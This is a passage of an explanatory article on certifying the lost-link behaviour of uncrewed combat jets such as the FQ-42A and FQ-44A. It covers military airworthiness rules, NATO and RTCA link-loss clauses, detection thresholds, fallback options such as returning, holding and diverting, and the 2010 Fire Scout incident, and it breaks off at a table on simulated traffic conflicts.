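# Certifying what uncrewed combat jets do when the command link is lost, jammed or spoofed

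## Uncrewed combat jets, their command links and airworthiness certification

An uncrewed combat jet is a jet aircraft with no one on board, built to carry weapons or to support armed aircraft in combat. People on the ground or in another aircraft direct it over a command link, the radio connection that carries orders to the aircraft and its status back. The link can fail because equipment breaks, because a hill or the curve of the earth blocks the signal, or because an opponent interferes, either by drowning the signal in noise (jamming) or by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real (spoofing). Since no pilot is on board to take over, engineers have to decide in advance what the aircraft will do by itself. An airworthiness authority, the official who judges whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly, has to accept their decision before the aircraft flies.

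When their command link was disrupted, older military drones usually followed some form of return-home procedure. The jets that the United States ordered in 2026 carry software that can pursue a task without step-by-step instructions, which makes their response to a disrupted link harder to choose and check.

### The aircraft

The US Air Force calls its semi-autonomous uncrewed jets Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and wants them to work with crewed fighters. It has ordered two types, the FQ-42A from General Atomics, maker of the Predator and Reaper drones, and the FQ-44A from Anduril. F stands for fighter and Q for uncrewed, according to General Atomics' *U.S. Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026), and a Y in front marks a prototype. The same jet is therefore called the YFQ-44A in accounts of test flights and the FQ-44A in contracts.

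Both programmes have moved fast. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, about 15 months after its development contract, and the YFQ-44A followed in October. AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* reports that the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. A YFQ-42A had crashed two months before the awards. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a later test in which a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target.

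The planned numbers have also grown. In June the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, spoke of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade, as The Tribune's *USAF awards production contracts for semi-autonomous collaborative combat aircraft* reported. By October the plan was 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, within an eventual fleet of about 1,000. This growth affects safety because several hundred jets will lose their links far more often than a handful of prototypes over a desert range, and sometimes while flying over people. Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, Turkey's Kızılelma, China's GJ-11 and Russia's S-70 Okhotnik are comparable aircraft.

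Early in October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, directed a YFQ-44A in flight. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that this was the first time, and that F-22s will be the first aircraft from which pilots direct CCA. According to ExecutiveGov, the pilot sent broad tactical instructions to one jet, and its software worked out how to carry them out through a series of manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the tasks or any details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The flight is decent evidence that a fighter pilot can task one of these jets while the link is up, but it provides no evidence of what the jet does when the link is down.

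### From an order to a control surface

Reports of an earlier flight describe the equipment between pilot and drone in more detail. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for the CCA in tests. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* describes how a computer module in the F-22 received the pilot's commands and a software-defined radio sent them to a matching radio on the drone. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* explains that the module lets the Air Force load new software, including software for controlling drones, onto a fighter designed long before anyone planned to use it that way. There is no public information on whether the October 2026 flight used the same equipment, though it seems likely to have used something similar.

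Ground operators can also command the jets. Military Times (2026) reported that a YFQ-42A carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours in February 2026. In August, the Air Force tested portable ground control stations, according to Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor*.

Suppose an uncrewed jet is ordered to patrol a block of airspace and report whatever enters it. The order goes first to the mission autonomy, the onboard software that decides how to carry out a tactical task. Engineers write some of this software by hand and train some of it on data. It chooses a search pattern and a height, points the sensors, and sends requests, such as a heading, a speed or a point to reach, to the flight autonomy. The flight autonomy is the software that keeps the aircraft flying, navigating and landing. It works out how far to bank and how much thrust to add, then sends commands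 to the actuators, the motors that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The aircraft reports its position, fuel and sensor findings back over the link.

The two kinds of software are separated partly for procurement reasons. The Air Force owns a standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, that fixes how mission autonomy connects to an aircraft, so that it can buy the airframe from one company and the tactical software from another. RTX Collins has flown its mission software on the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI has flown its own on the YFQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents this as a demonstration that mission software need not be tied to a particular aircraft. In June 2026 the service put six companies into a six-year pool for mission software. The open-architecture announcement does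 not explain how the flight autonomy on either jet works, so the description of that layer above is based on how uncrewed aircraft generally work.

The table shows what happens to the patrol order when the link fails. The last column is an inference from this division of labour, because the Air Force has not described how either jet behaves.

| Step | Where it happens | When the command link fails |
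|---|---|---|
| A person chooses a task | Fighter cockpit or ground station | Goes on, but new orders do not arrive |
| Radios carry orders up and status down | Between controller and jet | Stops |
| Mission autonomy plans the task | On board | Can go on with the last order, unless another function overrides it |
| Flight autonomy flies the aircraft | On board | Goes on |
| Actuators move the control surfaces | On board | Goes on |

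Losing the command link necessarily stops only radio communication. The jet still flies and may still be working through its task, but the operator can no longer supervise it, because they can neither change the order nor see how the jet is carrying it out.

Silence on the link can also be deliberate. The F-22 operates under very strict limits on radio emissions, because a transmission can give a stealth aircraft away. According to FlightGlobal, these limits have made full communication difficult even between the F-22 and other crewed aircraft. An uncrewed jet that turned for home at every pause would be poorly suited to flying with such a fighter. An aircraft therefore declares a lost link only when the command link has been unusable for longer than a set limit. It then follows its link-loss strategy, the approved plan for what it does next.

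### Who decides that it may fly

Airworthiness is the fitness of an aircraft and its control system to fly without unacceptable danger to people. The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) defines it more technically as the property of an air system configuration to "safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved usage limits.

The department's term "air system" covers the communications, the control station and any weapons as well as the aircraft, so the authority judges the command link too. The usage limits in the definition mean that an approval holds only for stated uses, so the same jet may be fit to cross an empty range but not a city. The policy also counts the electromagnetic spectrum as part of an aircraft's operating environment, along with temperature and moisture, which gives an assessor at least a textual basis for asking how the jet behaves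 when it is jammed.

Under the policy, the risk of losing aircrew may not apply to an unmanned system, but officials must still identify and accept the risks to people on the ground, property and the environment. For a CCA, they must presumably also consider the risk to the pilot of the fighter flying beside it.

The general who commands Air Force Materiel Command is the Air Force's airworthiness authority. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025) has that commander appoint a technical authority, whose engineers carry out the assessments and who can issue approvals on the commander's behalf. The office that runs the process must be independent enough of the acquisition programme and of operational pressure to be objective. An air system needs an approval before its first flight for the department. Where a timely assessment or approval is not feasible, military commanders may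 still fly the mission with "prudent risk mitigation measures", which is a large exception for combat aircraft.

The approval is either a military type certificate or a military flight release. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, each affirms that engineers assessed the aircraft against the required standards and that the appropriate official accepted the remaining risk.

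In 2024 the Air Force set out a faster route for major programmes, in which acquisition officials accept the high risks inherent in a design once before first flight and again in support of the type certificate. In between, engineers keep assessing the design during testing, aiming to "inform, rather than interrupt, the test campaign", as the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024) puts it. The memorandum named the T-7 trainer and the MQ-9B drone as programmes already on this route and mentioned a third without naming it. The Air Force has since replaced the underlying instruction, and public documents do not make clear how the CCA programme handles these steps. If it follows a similar route, the YFQ-44A's test flights show that someone accepted its risks for testing, but not that its link-loss behaviour has met the criteria for a fielded aircraft.

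### The certification basis and MIL-HDBK-516C

Assessors judge an aircraft type against its certification basis, the agreed list of criteria for that type. A U.S. Air Force bulletin, in force until 2021, listed the contents of the basis as the approved criteria, the standards, the methods of compliance and any exemptions. A criterion states what must be true of the aircraft, and the standard sets how well it must hold. The method of compliance is the kind of evidence that will count, such as a flight test or an analysis. An older bulletin in the same series required programme managers to get the technical authority's approval of this list by the critical design review, or before they began to show that the design complied. Early approval is sensible because a programme could otherwise write its criteria to fit its test results.

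Most of the criteria come from the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), a 527-page handbook known to engineers as MIL-HDBK-516C. It covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and each programme tailors it. Criteria for ejection seats don't apply to an uncrewed jet, for instance, but those for control stations and data links matter a great deal.

The handbook's scope statement describes it as guidance only and rules out citing it as a requirement. Under department policy, airworthiness authorities are to use it "when applicable", and under Air Force policy designs should comply substantially with the appropriate criteria before fielding. In practice, a criterion seems to become binding when the authority approves it as part of a particular aircraft's certification basis. The handbook alone therefore does not establish what an FQ-44A must do after losing its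 link. That would be in the aircraft's tailored certification basis, and none appears to be public for either CCA.

European practice is similar. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) follows the American handbook, and the agency's guidebook explains why military authorities tailor their criteria. Civil authorities apply the rules for an aircraft's category, whereas military authorities write a certification basis for each type from its design, role and missions, so a combat jet's intended use affects the requirements it must meet.

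Learned software fits this arrangement poorly. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) tells programme offices to expect extra tailoring when artificial intelligence supports a safety-critical function, mostly in the handbook's section on computer systems and software. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2024) expects machine learning in flight control or flight management to demonstrate reliability and fail-safe modes, but acknowledges that specific standards for certifying it are lacking. These difficulties are a strong reason to keep learned software in the mission autonomy and build the flight autonomy by conventional means.

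Frequent software updates also complicate certification. Airworthiness approval applies to a specific configuration, and the Air Force's 2022 instruction, since replaced, treated any change to the function or interface of an aircraft's software as a modification within its scope. The reference architecture, however, is meant to let the service change mission software quickly. The service can do this and keep its aircraft certified only if the airworthiness authority is convinced that each new tactical program leaves the safety case intact. It is hardest to be confident of this when the link is lost, because no operator can correct the program.

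### Going home, or carrying on

When an aircraft flown by hand from the ground loses its command link, its mission ends, because only the pilot could perform it and the pilot can no longer control the aircraft. An autopilot keeps it in the air, and the link-loss strategy only has to get it somewhere harmless. Planning the routes, heights and fuel may take careful work, but an assessor can check the plan against a map.

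The second aircraft, a CCA on the patrol described above, still has its last order, working sensors and software that can finish the job. After another F-22 and MQ-20 flight in early 2026, David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft company, said the autonomy had used onboard sensors to "make independent decisions", according to Military Times. Such an aircraft could go home, wait, rejoin its fighter or carry on.

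Commanders have good reason to want a CCA to continue its mission after losing its link, at least in contested airspace, where an opponent can attack the aircraft, its links or its navigation. If CCAs always flew home when they lost their links, an opponent with a good enough jammer could drive them away without firing a shot. Assessors have reason to prefer a jet that flies a fixed route to a runway, because one that keeps working unsupervised can end up in far more situations, and some of those depend on mission software that may be only a few weeks old.

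The airworthiness authority is responsible for safe flight within approved limits, not for deciding whether a patrol is worth finishing. It could use those limits to allow an aircraft to continue flying after a lost link inside a closed range but not over a town, even with the same software on board.

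## When a link counts as lost and what the standards require

A jet can follow its link-loss strategy only after its software has classified the link as lost. The software can detect only that expected messages have not arrived, and for the first half-second a gap looks the same whether a steep turn, a dead transmitter or a jammer caused it.

Command links typically carry a steady stream of short messages, even when the operator has no new order to give. The jet's receiver checks each message for errors and discards damaged ones. A link counts as lost when it has been unusable for longer than a set limit, so engineers must decide what counts as a usable message, how long the limit is, and what ends the lost-link state. If one good message were enough to end that state, a jet at the edge of radio range could alternate between turning for home and turning back every few seconds.

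ASTM (2022), an American standards body, instead defines a small civil drone's link as lost when the pilot can no longer positively control the aircraft because the link has degraded, failed or dropped out. It separately defines a link timeout, which runs from when the system has validated the loss to when it starts the lost-link procedure. The total delay is therefore the time taken to confirm the loss plus the timeout. If a jet flying at 250 metres a second took two seconds to confirm a loss and waited ten more before acting, it would travel 3 km before responding.

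### Delay, partial loss, silence and a busy operator

Several other conditions resemble a lost link from one end of the radio connection but not from the other.

Counting missing messages cannot reveal a slow link, because every message still arrives. *STANAG 4671*, NATO's airworthiness code for uncrewed aircraft, defines latency as the delay between sending a unit of data and receiving it. If every order reaches the jet two seconds late, the jet flies another 500 m before it begins each turn. Detecting the delay requires time stamps on the messages, and the designer has to choose an age at which an order is too old to obey.

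A link can also fail in one direction. Suppose that during the patrol described earlier, the uplink, which carries orders, fails while the downlink, which carries status reports, still works. The jet receives nothing and declares a lost link, and the operator can see this and warn other aircraft. A failure of the downlink alone is harder to handle, because the jet still receives every order and a monitor that only counts incoming messages detects no fault. Meanwhile, the operator's display has frozen and no longer shows where the jet is. One remedy is for the control station to include in each message the sequence number of the last status report it received, so the jet can detect that its reports are not getting through. The designer still has to decide whether the jet should then declare a lost link or keep obeying an operator who cannot see it.

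Planned radio silence helps keep a stealth fighter hidden, but a monitor that isn't programmed to expect it will treat it as a link failure. Receiving doesn't reveal a jet's position, so the uncrewed jet can stop sending status reports and still listen for orders. If the fighter must also stop transmitting, the jet needs to be told in advance when the silence will end, and its lost-link timer should start when a message fails to arrive at the agreed time. A real failure can go unnoticed until then. In ten minutes of agreed silence, a jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 150 km.

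The command link does not show whether the operator is too busy to answer. The radios keep exchanging routine messages whether or not anyone is looking at the screen, so a fighter pilot evading a missile may ignore a jet's request for minutes while the connection works perfectly. The link is not lost under ASTM's definition either, because the pilot could take control at any moment, but the jet is unsupervised during that time. Designers who want the jet to react to unanswered requests have to add a separate timer with its own fallback, and NATO's clauses on the command link do not require one.

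### How long to wait

A short limit makes the jet abandon its task over trivial gaps, and a long one leaves it flying uncommanded for longer. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows this trade-off.

Suppose the control station sends five messages a second, each with an independent 10% chance of going missing, and the jet declares a lost link after five misses in a row. A two-hour flight involves 36,000 messages. A run of five misses starts at a given message if the previous message arrived but this one and the next four go missing, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or nine in a million. The expected number of false declarations is therefore about 0.3 per flight, where "false" means that nothing was wrong beyond the link's ordinary losses. If the jet waits for ten misses instead, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.1¹⁰ and the expected number to about 0.000003 per flight.

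With the ten-message limit, a jet takes one second longer to declare the link lost, and at 250 metres a second it flies another 250 m in that time. If 1,000 jets each flew once, the five-message limit would produce more than 300 false declarations and the ten-message limit almost certainly none. The extra second is well worth accepting for a jet patrolling at height, but would be less so for one flying close to its fighter or descending towards a runway.

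The assumption that messages are lost independently is weak. Losses come in clusters, because whatever blocks one message usually blocks the next. When a jet banks, its body can come between its antenna and the control station (NATO calls this masking) and block the signal for the whole turn. A ridge blocks the signal until the jet has flown past it.

If the average loss stays at 10% but the message after a missing one has an 80% chance of going missing too, the link now drops out about once every ten seconds, for one second on average.

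| Misses in a row that count as loss | Time and distance flown | Expected declarations per flight, independent losses | Expected declarations per flight, clustered losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 s, 250 m | 0.3 | 295 |
| 10 | 2 s, 500 m | 0.000003 | 97 |
| 50 | 10 s, 2.5 km | Practically none | 0.01 |

Doubling the limit from five to ten reduces the number of declarations by a factor of 100,000 if losses are independent, but only by two-thirds if they are clustered. With clustered losses, the designer needs a limit of around ten seconds to make declarations rare. Knowing that the link loses 10% of its messages is not enough to tell which column applies. Choosing a limit properly requires recordings of how long the gaps last, from flights with hard turns and difficult terrain.

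Jamming invalidates the calculation in a different way, because an opponent chooses when messages are lost. If the jammer transmits continuously, a longer limit only delays the declaration of a lost link. An opponent who knew the limit was ten missed messages in a row could instead let every tenth message through. The jet would then never declare a lost link, even though 90% of its orders were failing.

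A second test, based on the share of messages lost over a period, would close this gap. Ground forces already combine the two kinds of test. Under Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025), a unit should switch from its primary means of communication to its alternate after two consecutive missed checks on a 15-minute schedule, or after packet loss stays above 50% for ten minutes. The same combination would suit a jet well, although those times would be far too long.

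### NATO's clauses on the command link

STANAG 4671 is the most detailed public attempt to turn all this into airworthiness requirements. The clauses below are quoted from Edition 1, which NATO issued in 2009. For the technical requirements, Edition 3, issued in 2019, refers to a separate publication, AEP-4671, whose wording may differ. Most of the code adapts European civil rules for small aeroplanes. The part on command links had no civil model, and its clause numbers carry a U to show they are unique to uncrewed aircraft. Book 1 contains the requirements, and Book 2 suggests acceptable means of compliance, which a manufacturer may replace with an equivalent if the authority agrees.

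NATO assumes by default that the crew can command the aircraft in every phase of flight, in both normal and emergency conditions. Its example of an exception is autonomous flight after the data link is lost.

Under the architecture requirement, U1603, no single failure in the link may lead to a "Hazardous or more serious event". NATO's glossary defines a hazardous event as, at worst, a forced landing or a controlled end to the flight that may destroy the aircraft but should not kill anyone. A catastrophic event, the next level up, covers uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash that could be fatal.

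The clause does not require two radios. A designer could presumably comply with one, provided its failure led to nothing worse than a safe automatic return. If there are several radios, Book 2 advises choosing frequencies that cannot interfere with each other. This guards against accidental interference, but a jammer with enough power and bandwidth could still disable all the radios at once.

NATO's definition of uncontrolled flight includes flight outside "pre-planned or contingency flight profiles/areas". A jet that has lost its link would therefore count as uncontrolled if it flew outside its approved area, even if its autopilot was working. For a jet that continues its patrol after losing the link, the boundary of that area matters as much as the quality of its software.

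**Monitoring (U1607).** The system must continuously monitor the integrity of the uplink and the downlink, at a refresh rate "consistent with safe operation". Monitoring both directions addresses the frozen-display problem in principle, but NATO does not prescribe what should happen when only one fails. The flight manual must give the link's maximum effective range at different heights and levels of availability. The control station must warn the crew when the link is likely to fail or when terrain is about to block it.

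An authority that agreed only an availability level for the link would know little about how often the jet would declare it lost. NATO defines availability as a long-term ratio, the time the radio channel works divided by the time it is scheduled to work. A link with 99% availability would be down for 72 seconds of a two-hour flight, on average. Those could be 72 one-second gaps, each too short to count as a lost link under a ten-second limit, or a single gap in which the jet flew 18 km.

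**Latency (U1611).** The flight manual must specify the link's delays under all relevant conditions. The delays must not make the aircraft unsafe in any probable environment or planned type of operation, and the authority must agree to them. NATO sets no maximum delay, which is reasonable because a delay that would be dangerous when an operator steers by hand may hardly matter when the operator only assigns tasks.

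**The link-loss strategy (U1613).** This is the central clause, and it has three requirements.

- The manufacturer must establish a link-loss strategy, get it approved and present it in the flight manual. It has to take account of the aircraft's emergency recovery capability, its means of ending the flight or reaching a safe place, which clause U1412 covers. Book 2 adds that the aircraft should store the pre-programmed flight path on board.
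- The strategy must include an automatic process for trying to re-establish the link "in a short reasonable time". According to Book 2, the aircraft should be able to try the original control station or any other available one.
- The crew must get a clear and distinct alert, by sound and by sight, for any total loss of the link.

Book 2 also defines a link as totally lost when it has "become degraded to a point that an emergency condition exists" under the clauses on emergency recovery and integrity monitoring. A link that still delivers the occasional message can therefore count as totally lost if it is too poor to fly on. NATO defines the loss by its consequences but gives no way to measure it. In the worked example, five or ten misses would comply, and presumably fifty would too, if the authority accepted the designer's account of when the emergency began.

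Book 2 suggests that after a total loss of the link, the control station should predict and display the aircraft's position from the mission plan, the progress made before the loss and the link-loss strategy. This may be the most demanding provision for a modern combat jet. The prediction is straightforward for a drone that flies a stored route home at a known speed. But if a jet's mission autonomy sets its own search pattern in response to what the sensors detect, the jet could soon be anywhere in a large area. A designer could shrink that area by confining the search to a small block of airspace, though this would limit the patrol.

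Reconnecting to any available control station is useful for a jet that may work with several fighters in one flight. It also gives an impostor more opportunities to connect, so the jet must be able to verify each station's identity.

Clauses U1615 and U1617 deal with two ordinary causes of missed messages. The antennas must give enough signal strength for safe operation in every attitude within the design limits, and the crew must get a warning before the airframe blocks the link. When control moves from one radio channel to another, the crew must keep continuous positive control, or the manufacturer must show that a gap is safe. Book 2 describes an overlapping transfer, in which the old connection ends only after the new one is acknowledged.

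Clause 1585(i) requires the flight manual to state the link-loss strategy and the emergency recovery procedures. Under clause 1583(r), it must also state the link's limitations and performance, and how losing the link affects the aircraft's performance limits. The authority must approve these parts of the manual, and the manufacturer must keep them separate from anything unapproved.

When a jet's mission software changes often, an update may alter what the jet does after losing its link. The approved manual is then wrong, and the operator may still be relying on it. A manufacturer could avoid this by keeping the link-loss strategy in the flight autonomy, which tactical updates do not change.

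### What NATO leaves out

The code covers military fixed-wing aircraft of 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly fly in shared airspace. Many combat jets fall within that weight range, but NATO warns that the requirements may be insufficient for aircraft used very differently from light civil aeroplanes. The scope statement also excludes several things that a combat jet does or is subjected to. NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019) keeps these exclusions and also excludes cybersecurity, although designers should consider it.

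One exclusion is the security of the command link from wilful interference, which covers jamming and false signals. There is a weak argument that Edition 1 covers jamming anyway, because clause U1605 requires protection of the link against electromagnetic interference, and the glossary defines that as any disturbance, "whether intentional or not". But the scope statement is explicit, and the advice in Book 2 on U1605 concerns interference from the aircraft's own systems and other radio links. Book 2 mentions spread-spectrum radios, which change frequency rapidly and are harder to disrupt or detect, but mainly as a way to stop links from interfering with each other.

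The code also excludes the carriage and release of weapons. An armed aircraft can still be certified under it if the weapon functions, when inactive, are robustly segregated from the rest of the system. The certificate would then cover the aircraft's airworthiness, and national authorities would have to assess the weapons under additional requirements.

The exclusion with the widest consequences is "non-deterministic flight", in which nobody has set the flight profile in advance or the crew cannot predict the aircraft's actions. In *Certified Category UAS*, DASA, Australia's military airworthiness authority, accepts Edition 3 as a basis for certification, with supplements. DASA considers automated contingency logic to be within the code because engineers have generally programmed the behaviour for each mission and the results are predictable. If a design allows non-deterministic operation,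 the applicant has to propose further requirements for approval.

The code was written to cover a patrol jet that responds to a lost link by dropping its task and flying a stored route. It probably doesn't cover a jet that carries on and chooses its own path, so the maker would have to write new requirements and persuade the authority to accept them. DASA limits this extra work to aspects with a direct and potentially negative effect on airworthiness, so it would apply to software that decides where to fly but might not apply to software that decides where to point a camera.

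DASA also fills some of the other gaps. It tells designers of armed aircraft to consider how weapons move to a predetermined safe state when the link is lost, and it applies its own cybersecurity requirements. It prescribes no design requirements for wilful interference with the link, but it expects the responsible organisations to address the problem robustly. Compliance with the code is useful evidence of careful design, though DASA noted in about 2021 that designers and authorities had not yet used the code much and that it lacked a proven safety record.

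### The American handbook

MIL-HDBK-516C covers more of what a combat jet does than NATO's code, which excludes weapons. Its predecessor already had a section on armament with criteria for safety interlocks.

In the handbook's earlier 2008 edition, the Department of Defense describes the criteria as qualitative and leaves the office running each programme to define words such as "acceptable". That office may not delete or change a criterion that applies to its aircraft, but it can add measurable values where they help. It must also write new criteria for capabilities the handbook does not fully address.

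A programme would add measurable values such as a lost-link limit. Using the invented numbers above, an office might write that the jet must declare a lost link within ten seconds of the last usable message and must not declare one falsely more than once in 100 flights. Engineers could test both parts of that requirement, which makes it much better than "acceptable".

The 2008 edition also allows tailoring for aircraft designed to be expendable, which could justify a simpler response to a lost link where a crash would cause only financial loss.

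The handbook is less clear about hostile interference. It has a section on electromagnetic effects, but having that section does not by itself mean the link must survive jamming. The US Air Force's *MIL-HDBK-516C Change Notice 8* (2022) deletes the criterion on licensing and certification of radio spectrum. This probably makes little difference to what a jet does when the link fails, because permission to use a frequency is mainly a legal question.

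### Civil guidance on predictable behaviour

NATO and the Pentagon leave most of the aircraft's behaviour after a lost link to the designer. That freedom has caused trouble in shared airspace. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* describes manufacturers and operators using different procedures, which made the aircraft less predictable to air traffic controllers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote each government drone's procedures into lengthy waivers, as Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* reports.

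*Standardized Lost C2 Link Procedures for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023), also known as DO-400, proposes a common procedure for uncrewed aircraft that lose their command and control (C2) link. It was produced by RTCA, an American body that develops aviation standards with industry and government. The procedure covers nearly all classes of airspace and every phase of flight, including taxiing. It is meant to let controllers and other pilots know what an uncrewed aircraft will do without knowing its type or operator, much as they know what a crewed aircraft will do when its voice radio fails.

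According to Unmanned Airspace, the procedures apply when the link is unavailable or interrupted for an "unacceptably long period of time". How long is unacceptable presumably depends on the phase of flight, since a ten-second interruption that is harmless in cruise may not be harmless just before touchdown. A separate document of more than 1,000 pages, RTCA's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for C2 Link Systems* (2023), covers the performance of the link itself. In its March 2026 programme, RTCA (2026) planned a standard for command links over mobile-phone networks for September 2026 and a revised standard for ground-based radio links for 2028.

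DO-400 is guidance for civil aircraft, and the FAA had not yet formally considered it when Unmanned Airspace reported its publication. It was not written for weapons, and it excludes emergency situations. RTCA notes that international discussions of standards treat a lost link as a rare event. That is a reasonable assumption for a cargo aircraft with two good radios, but a combat jet facing a competent jammer might lose its link on every flight.

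The guidance still applies to combat jets, because they share airspace with civil traffic when they fly to and from their ranges. Civil controllers would benefit from the predictability that RTCA wants. Over contested airspace, the same predictability would help an opponent, who could jam the link and wait along the published route. A CCA may therefore need at least two link-loss strategies and a reliable way to determine which one applies, and its certification basis would have to cover switching between them.

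## Returning, holding, diverting, continuing or ending the flight

Once a jet declares its link lost, its link-loss strategy selects a fallback, the action the jet will take. It can return to base, hold (circle in one place) until the link comes back, divert to another airfield, continue its task or end the flight. No single fallback suits every flight, so a strategy usually uses several in sequence. A jet might hold for a few minutes, then return, and divert only if it cannot land at its base.

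### Returning

Returning protects the aircraft and, if the stored route avoids towns, people on the ground. To return, the jet needs enough fuel, navigation that works without an operator, a route clear of terrain and traffic, and a runway where it can land by itself.

In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study of large civil drones, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues assumed that every aircraft would need a Category III instrument landing system. Its radio beams can guide an aircraft down in zero visibility, which an uncrewed aircraft needs because nobody on board can look for the runway. At the time, regulators had certified such systems only for crewed aircraft and had certified no landing system for routine uncrewed use.

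Military drones already land automatically. NATO's requirements for these landings call for the crew to monitor them over the command link and abort manually if necessary. If the link is lost, the crew can't abort, so the jet has to detect a bad approach by itself. If sensors on the ground guide the landing over a data link, the aircraft must also stay safe when that link fails.

A return can also fail because the software never starts it. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight at Patuxent River in Maryland. The helicopter should have flown back to base but headed north-west instead. The Navy later blamed a "software anomaly that allowed the aircraft not to follow its preprogrammed flight procedures", according to FlightGlobal (2010). The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!*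 (2010) reported that a user's action had contributed, so testing the software without its users might have missed the fault.

The helicopter flew about 37 km at 2,000 feet and crossed the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* found no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft, and a Navy spokesman in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles (64 km) from the city. The operators regained control after about 30 minutes, as IEEE Spectrum reported, by switching to another ground station. This supports NATO's advice that an aircraft should be able to reconnect to any available station. A jet flying at 800 km/h would cover 400 km in 30 minutes.

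The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then. Those hours were weak evidence that the return procedure would work, because an aircraft uses it only in the minutes after losing its link.

### Holding

Holding gives the operator time to restore the link and gives air traffic controllers time to move other aircraft. It works best when the cause is local or temporary. If a ridge is blocking the signal, for example, the jet can climb as it circles, although climbing may expose it to more enemy radars. Holding works poorly against jamming, because a jammer on the ground can keep transmitting longer than the jet can stay in the air, and a jet circling within range of enemy missiles is an easy target.

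To hold, the jet needs a clear block of airspace, navigation accurate enough to stay inside it and, above all, fuel. Suppose the patrol jet declares a lost link 300 km from base, with enough fuel for 40 minutes at its cruising speed of 800 km/h. The flight home takes 300/800 of an hour, or 22.5 minutes. If the strategy keeps a 10-minute reserve, perhaps for a second landing attempt, that leaves 40 − 22.5 − 10 = 7.5 minutes for holding. The jet must then turn back, even if the link is still down.

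A headwind of 100 km/h would lengthen the trip home to nearly 26 minutes and cut the hold to just over four. Flying away from base uses up the margin faster than holding does, because each minute outbound adds another minute to the return. In still air, a jet that kept flying straight outwards would have to turn back after 3.75 minutes.

This makes some civil waiting times unsuitable for a jet short of fuel. Sakakeeny and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper presented at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Under it, an aircraft would declare a loss after its link had been degraded for 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, or for four minutes elsewhere. Suppose the jet in the example had 40 minutes of fuel when the link first failed, rather than when it declared the loss. If it flew outwards for four minutes, covering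 53 km, before turning back, it would get home with 9.5 minutes of fuel, half a minute into its reserve.

It would be safer to end the hold based on fuel than on a timer. The flight autonomy can keep comparing the remaining fuel with the amount needed to get home plus the reserve, and turn the jet back when the two are equal. The calculation then also accounts for headwinds and any fuel the jet used before declaring the link lost.

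### Diverting

A closer airfield allows a longer hold. If the jet could also land 160 km away, it would need 12 minutes to get there and could hold for 18. After holding for 7.5 minutes, however, it could no longer reach home without using its reserve, so it would depend on the other airfield being open.

Diverting suits a jet that is damaged or short of fuel, or one whose route home crosses a city. The jet needs a stored list of airfields with suitable landing equipment and staff who know how to handle an uncrewed and possibly armed aircraft. The main weakness is that the list can go out of date, because without a link the operator cannot tell the jet that a runway has closed or the weather has changed. Planners can reduce this risk by storing more than one airfield and giving each an expiry time, after which the jet may no longer rely on it.

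### Continuing

Continuing the flight protects the mission, and perhaps the crew of a fighter that relies on the jet's sensors. To continue, the jet needs working navigation and sensors, a way to avoid other aircraft, and limits on where and how long it may fly. The typical failure is that the jet follows an order that no longer applies. For example, an operator might cancel a patrol two minutes after the link fails because friendly aircraft are about to cross the area, but the jet would not receive the cancellation and would keep searching there.

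In civil airspace, continuing is often the cautious choice because controllers already expect the aircraft's route. Under RTCA's guidance, as Sakakeeny and colleagues summarise it, an arriving aircraft flies to the end of its last clearance. It then completes any standard arrival route it has joined, goes to the point where its published approach begins, and lands from there.

Their study tested how much such procedures would disturb other traffic. They simulated 99 flights by a Cessna 208B, a small cargo aircraft, into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, and replayed the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights from the morning of 18 January 2022 as the surrounding traffic. The simulated Cessna flew each of nine routes 11 times, at ten-minute intervals. On four routes it continued its original flight plan, and on another four it followed the lost-link procedure and flew directly to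 the start of the approach. The team added a ninth route for flights from the south-east, with a detour around the busiest airspace.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the median number of other aircraft per flight that came within 1,000 feet vertically and a set distance horizontally. The first number is for 5 nautical miles (9.3 km), and the second is for 3 nautical miles (5.6 km).

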